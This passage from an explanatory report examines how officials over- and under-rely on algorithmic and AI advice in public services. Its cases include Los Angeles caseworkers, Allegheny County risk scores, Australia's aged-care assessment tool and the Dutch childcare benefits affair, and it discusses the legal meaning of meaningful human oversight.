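| 80% to 93% | 73% |
| 96% to 100% | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot helped on average, because caseworkers got only half the questions right on their own. But caseworkers with a nearly perfect chatbot still got about a quarter wrong, although copying its answers would have given them almost full marks. Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling-off the "AI underreliance plateau".

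The caseworkers also followed bad advice. On easy questions, caseworkers without a chatbot were right 75% of the time, but those who saw a wrong suggestion were right only about 30% of the time. The 30% figure is rough because only four easy questions came with wrong suggestions. The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy, and they reported following it about 70% of the time however accurate it was.

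On the 35 questions where some participants saw a wrong suggestion, caseworkers missed the right answer 27% of the time after right advice and found it only 19% of the time after wrong advice. The formula for yes-or-no cases fits these questions only loosely, because someone who rejects one wrong option can still pick another. Even so, the ratio of the second rate to the first is about 0.7, and caseworkers would need a ratio above 4 to improve on a chatbot that is 80% accurate.

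The test was harder than ordinary work because the researchers asked participants not to look anything up. A caseworker with a policy manual might catch more errors. Participants also did not have to work out what to ask, which made the test easier. A real chatbot for Los Angeles caseworkers scored 85% on the multiple-choice questions, but 76% when the researchers put a sample of them in open-ended form.

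### A faulty score in Allegheny County

Officials did better in a real service where they had other records to consult. Hotline workers in Allegheny County decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 they could see a risk score for the family, from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk of a child's removal from home was 18 or above, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

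The county later discovered that a software fault had fed the formula wrong data, so some of the scores on the workers' screens were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool arrived. The workers had paid attention to the tool, investigating 71% of the families whom the corrected scores put in the highest risk group, compared with 58% of similar families before the tool arrived.

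But they did not follow it blindly. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the workers investigated nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the rest. The outcomes supported their choices. Of the families in that range that social workers visited, they opened a case for more than half of those with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others.

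The workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. When the system wrongly flagged a family as requiring investigation, they still investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all flagged families. Overstated scores below the top of the scale had little visible effect on their decisions. A family could therefore receive an unnecessary visit because of a software fault.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers succeeded because they had heard the call themselves, could open the records that the formula had misread, and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. It was enough for them to keep using their other evidence, even if they didn't notice that the software was faulty. Nobody knows whether recruits who had always had a score would do as well. Most of the errors were small, and the recalculated score is only a prediction, so the study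 can't establish how many children the workers' judgement protected.

### When advice fits a stereotype

In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, published three Dutch experiments on selective adherence. Participants judged teachers with the help of a prediction that contradicted other evidence about the teachers' performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had.

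Members of the public followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. However, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. This pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, the effect could return as memories of the scandal fade.

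The experiments found no automation bias, in the sense of people deferring more to an algorithm than to an expert. People may still have trusted both too much. The experiments do show why an agency should count overrides separately for different groups of people. Officials who override a fifth of all recommendations might be overriding half of the unfavourable ones for one group and hardly any for another.

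### The case for following the system

If officials who receive a system's advice do worse than the system would alone, an agency might reasonably tell them to stop second-guessing it. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

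The same researchers have since repeated their review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. In Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a moderate improvement, but trailed the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. That comparison is also slightly too strict, since picking whichever did better in each experiment partly selects for luck. Still, the two reviews reached the same result with almost no studies in common.

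In a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, its AI system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the AI was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while the physicians, who had reference materials, were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%. With gaps this large, a physician would need unusually good reasons to override the system.

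A simulated case has a known answer, and anyone who asks the right questions can get the information needed to reach it. Real patients forget things and contradict themselves, and some leave before the test results arrive. A benefits claim may have no right answer until somebody finds a missing document. Simulations also usually have sound inputs, whereas Allegheny County's formula received wrong data for months without anyone realising. If the county had ordered its staff to follow the score because it had done well in tests, they would have followed the faulty scores too.

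The argument for deferring to a system is strong where an agency has measured both the system and its staff on its own cases, found the system clearly better, and has some way to notice when the data go wrong. It is much weaker where the only evidence comes from a benchmark. Instead of having staff follow the system on everything, an agency can also give people and the system different parts of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that combinations of people and AI did better when the experimenters had divided the work this way, although tasks that are easy to divide may also be ones where working together is easier.

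### Language models in casework

An official can weigh a risk score, which is a single number, against the case file. But if a language model summarises the whole file and the official reads only the summary, they have nothing to weigh it against.

Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 people involved with AI in British public services, mainly in local councils. One said a social worker had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, then read the summary and found that it described something completely different. If the social worker had not checked it, the interviewee said, the person concerned might not have received the right care plan.

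The story is second-hand and exists only because somebody caught the error, so it doesn't show how often such summaries are wrong or how many wrong ones go unnoticed. The councils may not know either, since the interviewees reported that error rates rarely came up in discussions of AI. They also described staff who put confidential case notes into ChatGPT and relied on its answers without much thought. These staff used it secretly, and an agency can't measure reliance on a tool it doesn't know its staff are using. One interviewee said that the council's AI policy was full of jargon and buried somewhere.

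Language models may also be least reliable on long cases, where officials most need help. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at a large Canadian child welfare agency. A model read 6,031 case notes from 100 families and labelled whether each note showed work towards the family's agreed goals, and one of the researchers labelled the same notes by hand. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement), was 0.60 for the shortest cases but 0.40 to 0.47 for the two longest groups. In the second-longest group, the model marked progress in 47% of the notes where the researcher found none.

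The researchers used a small model that could run on local computers because the notes were too sensitive to send elsewhere. They had also removed names that would have helped the model follow who did what. A larger model might do better, but some of the disagreement would remain because the notes were ambiguous. In one family, the plan was for the parents to work with a mediator, but the caseworker had reluctantly ended up mediating between them, and even the agency's own staff had to discuss whether that counted as progress. A caseworker who came to trust the model on short, simple cases could easily trust it too much on a long one.

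In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied a different weakness, where models decide a claim without all the necessary facts. They wrote 250 questions about unemployment benefit in Colorado, using the state's training materials for officials who rule on claims. In 56% of the questions, they deliberately left out something essential. For example, a worker who quits over a pay cut may qualify for benefit, but only if they objected to the cut. If the file does not mention an objection, the model should ask whether the worker made one before deciding the claim.

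Four leading AI systems, all since overtaken by newer ones, had access to the relevant law and guidance and got 84% to 90% of the complete cases right. On the incomplete cases, they correctly withheld a decision only 15% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classed the claimant as ineligible in 68% of the incomplete cases, though none contained a disqualifying fact.

When told to hold back if information was missing, GPT 5.2 recognised 90% of the incomplete cases, up from 30%, but it became too cautious and its accuracy on complete ones fell from 85% to 68%. Afane and colleagues got better results by splitting the task into three steps. The first lists what the law requires, the second checks each requirement against the facts, and the third reviews the first two before any ruling. This method scored 89% on both complete and incomplete cases. Real files are messier than questions with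 one fact removed, and the researchers have not tested whether officials make better decisions with the checklist this method produces.

People may be slow to notice a missing fact once they have a confident answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which participants answered questions with or without access to a chatbot and could always decline to answer. Those with the chatbot declined less often, even when its advice was wrong and they had a financial reason to be accurate. The participants were members of the public, but officials face a similar choice when they decide whether to rule on a claim or ask for another document.

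### Workload, targets, interface and blame

Some officials rely too much on a system because their working conditions leave them little choice. Research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that complex tasks and time pressure both increase over-reliance. If an assessment takes 20 minutes to read and its summary takes two, a social worker with five minutes per case cannot read the assessment to check the summary against it, however conscientious they are. A manager who counts on the full time saving has in effect decided that nobody will read the original.

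Targets that reward only finished cases have a similar effect. American states must decide unemployment claims on time, and gathering facts often takes the longest. An official who asks a former employer for more evidence may improve the decision but miss the deadline. A system that always supplies an answer makes the deadline easier to meet, whether or not there is enough evidence to decide the claim.

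Even a small amount of extra work discourages people from correcting an AI system's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which reviews research on AI's risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Officials will therefore be less likely to reject a wrong recommendation if they can accept it with one button but must fill in a page of boxes to reject it. Under Allegheny County's rule about supervisors, a worker could investigate a high-scoring family without asking anyone, but deciding not to investigate took extra effort.

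High accuracy can make people careless. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. If only one output in a thousand is wrong, an official who checks them all may go for weeks without finding an error, and will be tempted to stop checking.

Blame can push an official to follow advice that they believe to be wrong. Let q be the official's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, F the blame for wrongly following it, and O the blame for wrongly overriding it. In a yes-or-no case, an official who wants only to avoid blame will override when q × F > (1 − q) × O, or equivalently

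q > O / (O + F)

If wrongly following advice and wrongly overriding it bring equal blame, an official trying to avoid blame overrides whenever the advice is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override brings four times as much blame, because the official can no longer point to the system's recommendation, the official overrides only when more than 80% sure that the advice is wrong. An official who is 70% sure that a family is safe will therefore still send an investigator if the system recommends it. The threshold falls below 50% if managers treat following a bad recommendation as the worse offence.

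De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people show less automation bias when they have to account for their decisions to others, so removing blame altogether would not solve the problem. The formula suggests that people should have to account for following advice as well as for rejecting it.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Having the system explain its advice might help officials judge when to rely on it, but explanations can also mislead. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that AI improved people's performance more in experiments where it gave explanations, though other differences between the experiments may be responsible. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Facebook's news feed, which found that explanations helped people understand how the system worked but not judge whether its output was correct. They add that if the Allegheny score had come with an explanation,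 workers might have spotted the fault, or might have trusted the explanation and not opened the records.

General warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes have had limited success, according to Gosciak and colleagues, and may discourage people from following good advice as well as bad. Confidence scores do little to improve accuracy when people and the model tend to get the same questions wrong. Word-for-word quotations from the rules look more promising because a caseworker can check them, though a caseworker with no time to read them will gain little. So far there is evidence that quotations increase trust, but the researchers are still testing whether they increase accuracy.

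Aversion has a better-established remedy. In later experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its output, even if that made the result less accurate. An agency that allows small adjustments may lose some accuracy in each case but gain more overall if its staff would otherwise ignore the system. Use can also fall after officials start using a tool. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use of a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles tended to decline during a 14-week pilot.

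An agency could ask officials to record their own judgement before they see the advice, much as Pittsburgh's forecasters now do. This would preserve an independent opinion and show how often the advice changes it. Because it takes more time, the agency might do it only for a random sample of cases or for the decisions that do the most harm when they are wrong.

An agency can also adapt the method that Gosciak and colleagues used by giving its officials practice cases with known answers, attaching correct advice to some and wrong advice to others, and counting how often the officials follow each kind. The planted errors would not harm any claimant. The agency should not just ask its staff whether they find the tool reliable, since the caseworkers in Los Angeles had almost no idea how accurate theirs was.

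## When human oversight is real

A person oversees an output if they can find out that it is wrong and can change or stop it before it affects someone. Agencies often describe human oversight by pointing to the people in the process, such as whoever enters the data or signs the letter, but it is more useful to look at what those people can do.

### Five conditions

Whether an official can do this depends on five conditions:

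1. The official has the authority to replace the result with a different one.
2. They have enough information to judge it, including evidence from outside the system and some account of how the system reached its result.
3. They have time to examine that information.
4. They are competent in the subject and know what kinds of mistakes the system makes.
5. They do not suffer for disagreeing with it.

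A failure in any one of these conditions can make the others useless, so weaknesses multiply. An official without authority corrects no wrong outputs, however skilled they are. Suppose instead that an official has full authority and has the information that would expose 80% of wrong outputs. They have time to look properly at half of those, recognise 70% of the errors they look at, and act on 60% of the errors they recognise. They will correct about 17% of all wrong outputs (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6). Training that raised recognition from 70% to 90% would increase this to 22%, and enough time for every case would double the original figure to 34%.

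Suppose an official may override any result but must justify each override at length, and their manager grades staff on consistency. An ordinary case takes 20 minutes, and the written justification adds 40. In an eight-hour day, the official can finish 24 cases by accepting every result. If one result in ten is wrong and the official corrects every error, they can finish only 20 cases and will miss a target that colleagues who correct nothing can meet.

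The grade adds to the pressure. If it measures how often the official agrees with the system, every override lowers it, even correct ones. If it measures agreement with colleagues who face the same paperwork, the effect is much the same, because most of them will have accepted the system's result. The official has authority, and may have all the necessary information and skill, but will probably use them only on errors glaring enough to seem worth the trouble.

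Asking officials for reasons can improve oversight. People who must account for their decisions show less automation bias, and an agency can use the recorded reasons to find where its system goes wrong. The agency could ask for two sentences instead of two pages, ask for reasons for a sample of acceptances as well as for overrides, and grade officials on whether a colleague who re-examines the case agrees with their overrides.

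### How Australia's assessment tool sets a funding level

Australia's Support at Home programme, which began on 1 November 2025, pays for services that help older people stay in their own homes. An assessor from an organisation under contract to the government interviews the older person, usually at home, and enters the answers in a digital form called the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then turns the answers into a funding level.

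The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law, describes three layers in the calculation. The first identifies what the person can and cannot do. The second measures how well existing support meets their needs. The third adjusts for "compounding factors", complications that make one person harder to care for than another with similar abilities and support. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the criteria for the first two layers, but they do not specify the regression equations (formulas fitted to past data) that make up the third.

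The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the whole system as a rules-based algorithm. The algorithm is much closer to Robodebt's arithmetic than to a neural network, and anyone with the equations and a person's answers could retrace the result.

The result is one of eight levels of support, worth from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to the Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. People with lesser needs may instead get help from an older programme, and some get none. An error of one level changes a person's funding by about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. A second algorithm decides their priority, and so how long they wait for the money.

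According to the same article, designers would ideally build such a tool by assessing a large number of people, recording the services each one received, and finding out which services led to good outcomes. There is no public evidence that anyone did this for the Integrated Assessment Tool. Experts instead used people's answers to estimate how much support those people would need, and experts can disagree. The tool also draws on 11 separate clinical questionnaires, each with its own error rate, and those errors can accumulate.

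A second official, the assessment delegate, signs off the result without having met the older person. Delegates check the entries against the assessor's notes. The decision is legally theirs, but they must make it according to the criteria in the Rules.

### The removal of the override

Assessors originally expected to have more power. In 2023, the government tested the tool's questions in a three-month trial that produced 22,002 assessments, and the department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. The consultants mainly considered whether the data could support a system that worked alongside human funding decisions. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it determine anyone's funding. Their review did not cover whether it would perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker. They also found that few people had taken the cognitive tests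 during the first half of the trial.

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early departmental guidance promised assessors an override, but the department removed it before the new programme began. Officials prepared talking points for calls to the assessment organisations on the eve of the launch. Assessors recommending ongoing home support now had to accept the algorithm's result, though they could still override it to recommend residential care or short-term help, such as end-of-life care. The software would still let them enter a different level of home support if they gave a reason, but the department planned to monitor such overrides and raise them with the assessors' employers as part of contract management. It promised to be "supportive and educational" at first.

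The department justified this on legal grounds, advising that the Rules define each funding level so tightly that nobody has the power to approve a different one. This explains why assessors had to comply, but the government wrote the Rules and could have included an exception.

Officials also drafted an answer to the question of how they knew the algorithm would get the right result without an assessor's clinical judgement. They would say that the algorithm was built on data from more than 22,000 assessments, and that assessors still used their judgement when they filled in the form. A large dataset can make a formula more precise, but checking whether the funding levels are right requires comparing them with what people turned out to need.

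### The government's case for consistency

Aged care minister Sam Rae has defended the design in several interviews. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive* (2026), some people had waited up to ten months for an assessment under the old system. About A$4 billion sat unspent in the accounts of people who had been given more than they used, while others went without care. Rae mainly argues that a human always makes the clinical assessment, and that the automated part only applies the Rules, which "have to be the same for everyone".

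This argument is serious because many different organisations carry out the assessments, and an older person's funding should not depend on which one assesses them. The budget is also limited, so an assessor who is generous to one person may lengthen the wait for another.

Some of the evidence for it is weaker. In June 2026, Rae said that the median wait for an assessment was now less than a month (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National*). But an assessor can override a result only after the assessment, so it is hard to see how the ban shortened the wait. Unspent money also has more than one possible cause. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that the government underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, which Rae blamed on care providers' limited capacity.

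The algorithm also guarantees less consistency than Rae's argument suggests. Identical answers always lead to the same funding level, but two assessors may record different answers for the same person. An assessor who thinks the funding level is too low may be tempted to exaggerate the answers until it rises, which would leave the department with a false record of the person's needs. With an override, the department would have the original answers and the assessor's reason for disagreeing with the result.

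A rule can also make the same mistake repeatedly. Liao reports that the tool repeatedly underestimated how urgently people with motor neurone disease needed help. The disease is incurable and can progress very fast. If assessors had been able to override the tool, they could have moved these patients up the queue one at a time. Instead, the patients had to wait until June 2026, when the government announced that it would amend the Rules to give them priority. Rae also ordered a three-month review of how the tool sets priorities.

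### Who asked for a review, and what happened

An older person who disagrees with the result has 28 days to ask the department for a review, which can take up to 90 days. From November 2025 to early June 2026 the department received 989 requests, compared with 170 in the whole of the previous financial year under the old system. That is about ten times as many per month. By early June it had finished with 606 of them. Liao gives these outcomes:

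| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for | 65 |
| Total finalised | 606 |

Of the 224 decisions that the department either affirmed or changed, it changed 132 (59%). This is not the tool's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have received a wrong result. The department may also have changed some decisions because the assessor had entered something wrongly, rather than because of a flaw in the algorithm.

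The fact that only about half of one per cent of assessments go to review does not show that the other 99.5% are right, although Rae has cited it as reassurance. Most people do not know how the tool produced their result, so they have little basis for challenging it. Some are too ill to spend three months on a dispute, and the presenter of the Melbourne programme passed on to Rae a warning that people would be dead by the end of it. Robodebt's officials made a similar mistake when they treated a recipient's silence as confirmation of a debt.

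A complaint does not prove an error either. A woman told the same programme that her husband's care had fallen from 14 hours a week to nine and a half. Rae replied that nobody's budget could go down after a reassessment, and the presenter suggested that higher prices might explain the lost hours. If so, letting assessors override the algorithm would not have prevented the reduction.

### The Ombudsman's report and the official response

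The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, began investigating in April 2026 and published his report on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors had no authority to replace a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. The department had also failed to follow two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One was to publish business rules and algorithms, explain automated decisions in plain language and give people a way to seek review. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions.

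The Ombudsman did not measure the algorithm's clinical accuracy or establish how often people received the wrong result. Dubbo Photo News reports Anderson's view that many outcomes were inappropriate, but that is not a measured error rate. The investigation's firmest findings are about the law, the department's conduct and how little the department had explained.

Anderson called the tool a "technological black box". A departmental official had written a year earlier that it was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. Both statements can be true, because even a simple formula is opaque to people who have never seen it. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, 20 days before the report came out. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce people's results.

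The department's evidence of testing also had a gap. It cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not checked that all assessors held the clinical qualifications their work required, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. This weakens both the government's claim that highly trained people supply the data and the case for simply trusting assessors' judgement over the algorithm's.

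One of the ten recommendations was to change the law so that a delegate could substitute a different decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to a narrower escalation route, which Rae had outlined in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026). From July, a delegate who was satisfied with the answers but thought the result didn't meet the person's needs could refer the case to the head of the department, who would decide. Rae expected very few such cases and accepted that they would take longer.

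This would give someone the authority to change a result, but they would be further removed from the older person than either the assessor or the delegate. How well it works depends largely on how much effort a referral takes and whether delegates can refer cases freely. If each referral needs a long submission, and the department treats frequent referrals as a sign of poor performance, delegates will be in the same position as the official graded on consistency. The Ombudsman doubted that the route was enough.

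The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, due in the first half of that year. Other politicians want to go further. On 2 July the Senate passed an opposition bill to restore the override, with only the governing Labor Party against, according to The Weekly Source (2026). A Senate committee also called in November for assessors to have an override.

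### When the law treats a decision as automated

European law had to define what counts as human involvement, because its main protection applies only to decisions made without it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

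In guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, European data protection authorities advised that an agency cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve them without review. Under the guidelines, oversight must be meaningful and not a token gesture. The person responsible must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

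The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, when it held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned someone who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, gave the lender negative information about them. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a score and that lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost every case.

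The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA, which did know, would not have had to explain it. The same gap could arise whenever one public body acts on a score that another has produced.

The ruling does not define "strongly". How often officials depart from the score is an obvious measure, but it can mislead, because someone who accepts 99% of results may be rubber-stamping them or may be carefully checking a system that is nearly always right. To tell the two apart, a court would need to know what happened to the results that were wrong.

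The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new provisions, in force since February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

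The Act also relaxed the rules on automated decisions. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. An agency that can show meaningful human involvement in the original decision avoids these duties, so it has a reason to overstate what its staff do.

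The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, explains meaningful involvement in its guidance on AI, which it first wrote before the Act. It says reviewers should weigh a system's recommendation rather than routinely apply it, consider all the available data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. Reviewers also need time to do this. Penalties for overriding the system are easier to overlook, because a manager can discourage overrides without changing anyone's formal powers.

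By this standard, HMRC's suspensions of Child Benefit look doubtful, because a match with travel records was nearly always enough for staff to stop the money. Australia's tool is outside both laws, but it makes a useful test case. People gather and check the answers, but nobody involved can change the resulting funding level. Setting that level would probably count as a solely automated decision in the EU or the UK. It could still be lawful, since in the EU, for example, a statute with suitable safeguards can authorise such decisions. The classification determines which protections people are owed, but it isn't a judgement of the tool's quality.

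### The argument for a human in the loop

Many policies assume that a person's involvement makes an automated system acceptable. The EU's AI Act, for one, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Any system will sometimes be wrong.
2. A person who reviews its outputs will catch the errors that matter.
3. That person can take responsibility for the decision.
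4. A system that would be unacceptable alone is therefore acceptable with a person reviewing it.

Reviewers vary in how many of a system's mistakes they catch. The Los Angeles caseworkers caught few of their chatbot's errors, while Allegheny County's hotline workers made up for many of the scores that were too low. A reviewer can fairly be held responsible for an error only if they had a real chance of catching it.

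Even a good reviewer cannot make up for a bad enough system. If a tool is wrong in 20% of cases and officials correct half of its errors without adding any of their own, 10% of decisions will still be wrong. Some faults are also in the method itself, so reviewing individual cases cannot fix them. A diligent official reviewing Robodebt's debts one by one could have cancelled the absurd ones, but the method would still have been unlawful for the rest.

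### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 policies on human oversight and finds two problems. First, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies create a false sense of security as a result, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial tools. Vendors and agencies can also deflect blame for a bad tool onto the official who failed to correct it.

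Green would shift the burden to institutions. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for a decision before using it, and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with their approval.

The Australian case supports much of this. Ministers answered questions about the algorithm by stressing that a person carries out every assessment. That is true, but it does not show whether the funding levels are right. Restoring the override would not show this either. If the algorithm set funding too low for people with dementia, for example, assessors would have to notice and correct the error in each case, whereas the department could fix the formula once.

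The Allegheny study shows that people can sometimes oversee a system well, at least when they have other evidence and experience from before it arrived. This counts against treating human oversight as hopeless, though Green could accept the finding, since the proposal asks for evidence that oversight works.

Institutions fail too, as the Ombudsman's office did when it cleared Robodebt in 2017 based on misleading information. Requiring approval in advance would give agencies a strong reason to produce reassuring paperwork.

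The last reply is that reviewers cannot anticipate every person a tool will be used on. Somebody has to be able to respond when an older woman mentions that the neighbour who cooks for her is moving away and the form has no box for that. Green's proposal would not rule this out. Agencies need both to test the tool as a whole and to let someone deal with the cases it does not fit.

### The opposite risk

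Giving officials a free hand also causes problems, because outcomes can depend on who decides the case. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Preventing such disparities is the best reason for having a common rule in home care.

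Overrides can also bring prejudice into a system that treats similar cases the same way. A 2011 Kentucky law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but let judges override it. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores.

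Overrides can reduce errors overall but make funding less equal between groups. For example, an algorithm might set funding too low for 100 people in each of two groups of 1,000 people with the same needs. If assessors override it and correct 70 of these errors in one group but only 30 in the other, 30 people remain underfunded in the first group and 70 in the second.

| People with too little funding | Group A | Group B | Total |
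|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Override allowed | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The override halves the number of errors and leaves both groups better off, but it creates an inequality between them. Someone who only wants fewer people to go without enough care will prefer it, while someone who thinks the state must above all treat equal needs equally may not. A fixed budget makes the choice harder, because the extra money for group A may leave less for people in group B who are still in the queue.

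An agency can allow overrides and still supervise them. It could let assessors move a result by one level with a short reason, and require a second clinician's agreement for anything more. It could count overrides by assessor and by group of claimants, and have someone else reassess a random sample of cases, including some where the assessor accepted the result. Large differences between assessors would suggest a need for training. If most assessors kept raising the result for the same condition, the formula would probably be at fault. The department might have discovered the problem with motor neurone disease this way, without waiting for patients and their families to complain.

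## Who is responsible when a system fails

Nobody can fairly blame an assessor for a funding level that the assessor had no power to change. The older person may still deserve compensation, and somebody may still have to explain the result. Calling someone responsible for a harm can mean at least five things:

1. They caused it, by doing or failing to do something without which it would not have happened.
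2. They had a duty to prevent it, usually because of the post they held.
3. They deserve blame for it, because they did wrong and have no good excuse.
4. They owe compensation for it, which the law may require even of people who did nothing wrong.
5. They owe an explanation of it to someone entitled to ask.

A drunk driver who hits a parked car is responsible in all five senses of the word, but when a public body acts on a system's output, different people may be responsible in each sense.

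### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Netherlands covers between a third and 96% of childcare costs for parents who work or study, depending on their income. The tax authority used to pay benefits first and check claims later. In 2013 the broadcaster RTL Nieuws revealed that a gang had exploited this to claim other benefits for people who then left the country, and parliament demanded tougher action against fraud. By a common estimate, the authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2005 and 2019, and often demanded tens of thousands of euros from them.

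Some parents came under suspicion because of a machine-learning risk model that scored applications by how likely they were to be wrong. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. Until 2018, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. Amnesty International later found that the officials received no reason for a high score, so they had little information beyond the score itself.

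A special anti-fraud team picked out other parents without using a model. It investigated whole childminding agencies on the assumption, unsupported by any figures, that 80% of their clients were cheating. In 2014 the authority classed 317 clients of one Eindhoven agency as fraudsters, although visits to 16 of the agency's childminders had found no evidence of fraud. Almost all of the 317 had dual nationality.

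The recovery rule turned small mistakes into large debts. Suppose a year of childcare costs €15,000 and the benefit covers 80% (€12,000). The parent should pay the other €3,000 but pays only €2,500. Under a proportionate rule, the parent would keep 80% of the €14,500 actually spent and repay €400. The Dutch authority demanded the whole €12,000 back. If it decided that a parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, it also refused them the standard repayment plan. Under that plan, it would have written off whatever they could not repay in two years.

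Parents appealed, but for years the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, agreed with the authority that the law required full repayment. The legislation had no hardship clause to allow exceptions. In October 2019 the court reversed itself and held that the authority could take proportionality into account. Until then its rulings had reassured officials, much as the Ombudsman's 2017 report reassured officials about Robodebt.

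Others had already objected in 2017. The National Ombudsman urged the authority to compensate 232 of the Eindhoven parents, and Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's lawyers, advised it to stop fighting parents in court. The authority did neither, and the affair became widely known only in September 2018, when RTL Nieuws and the newspaper *Trouw* reported on it.

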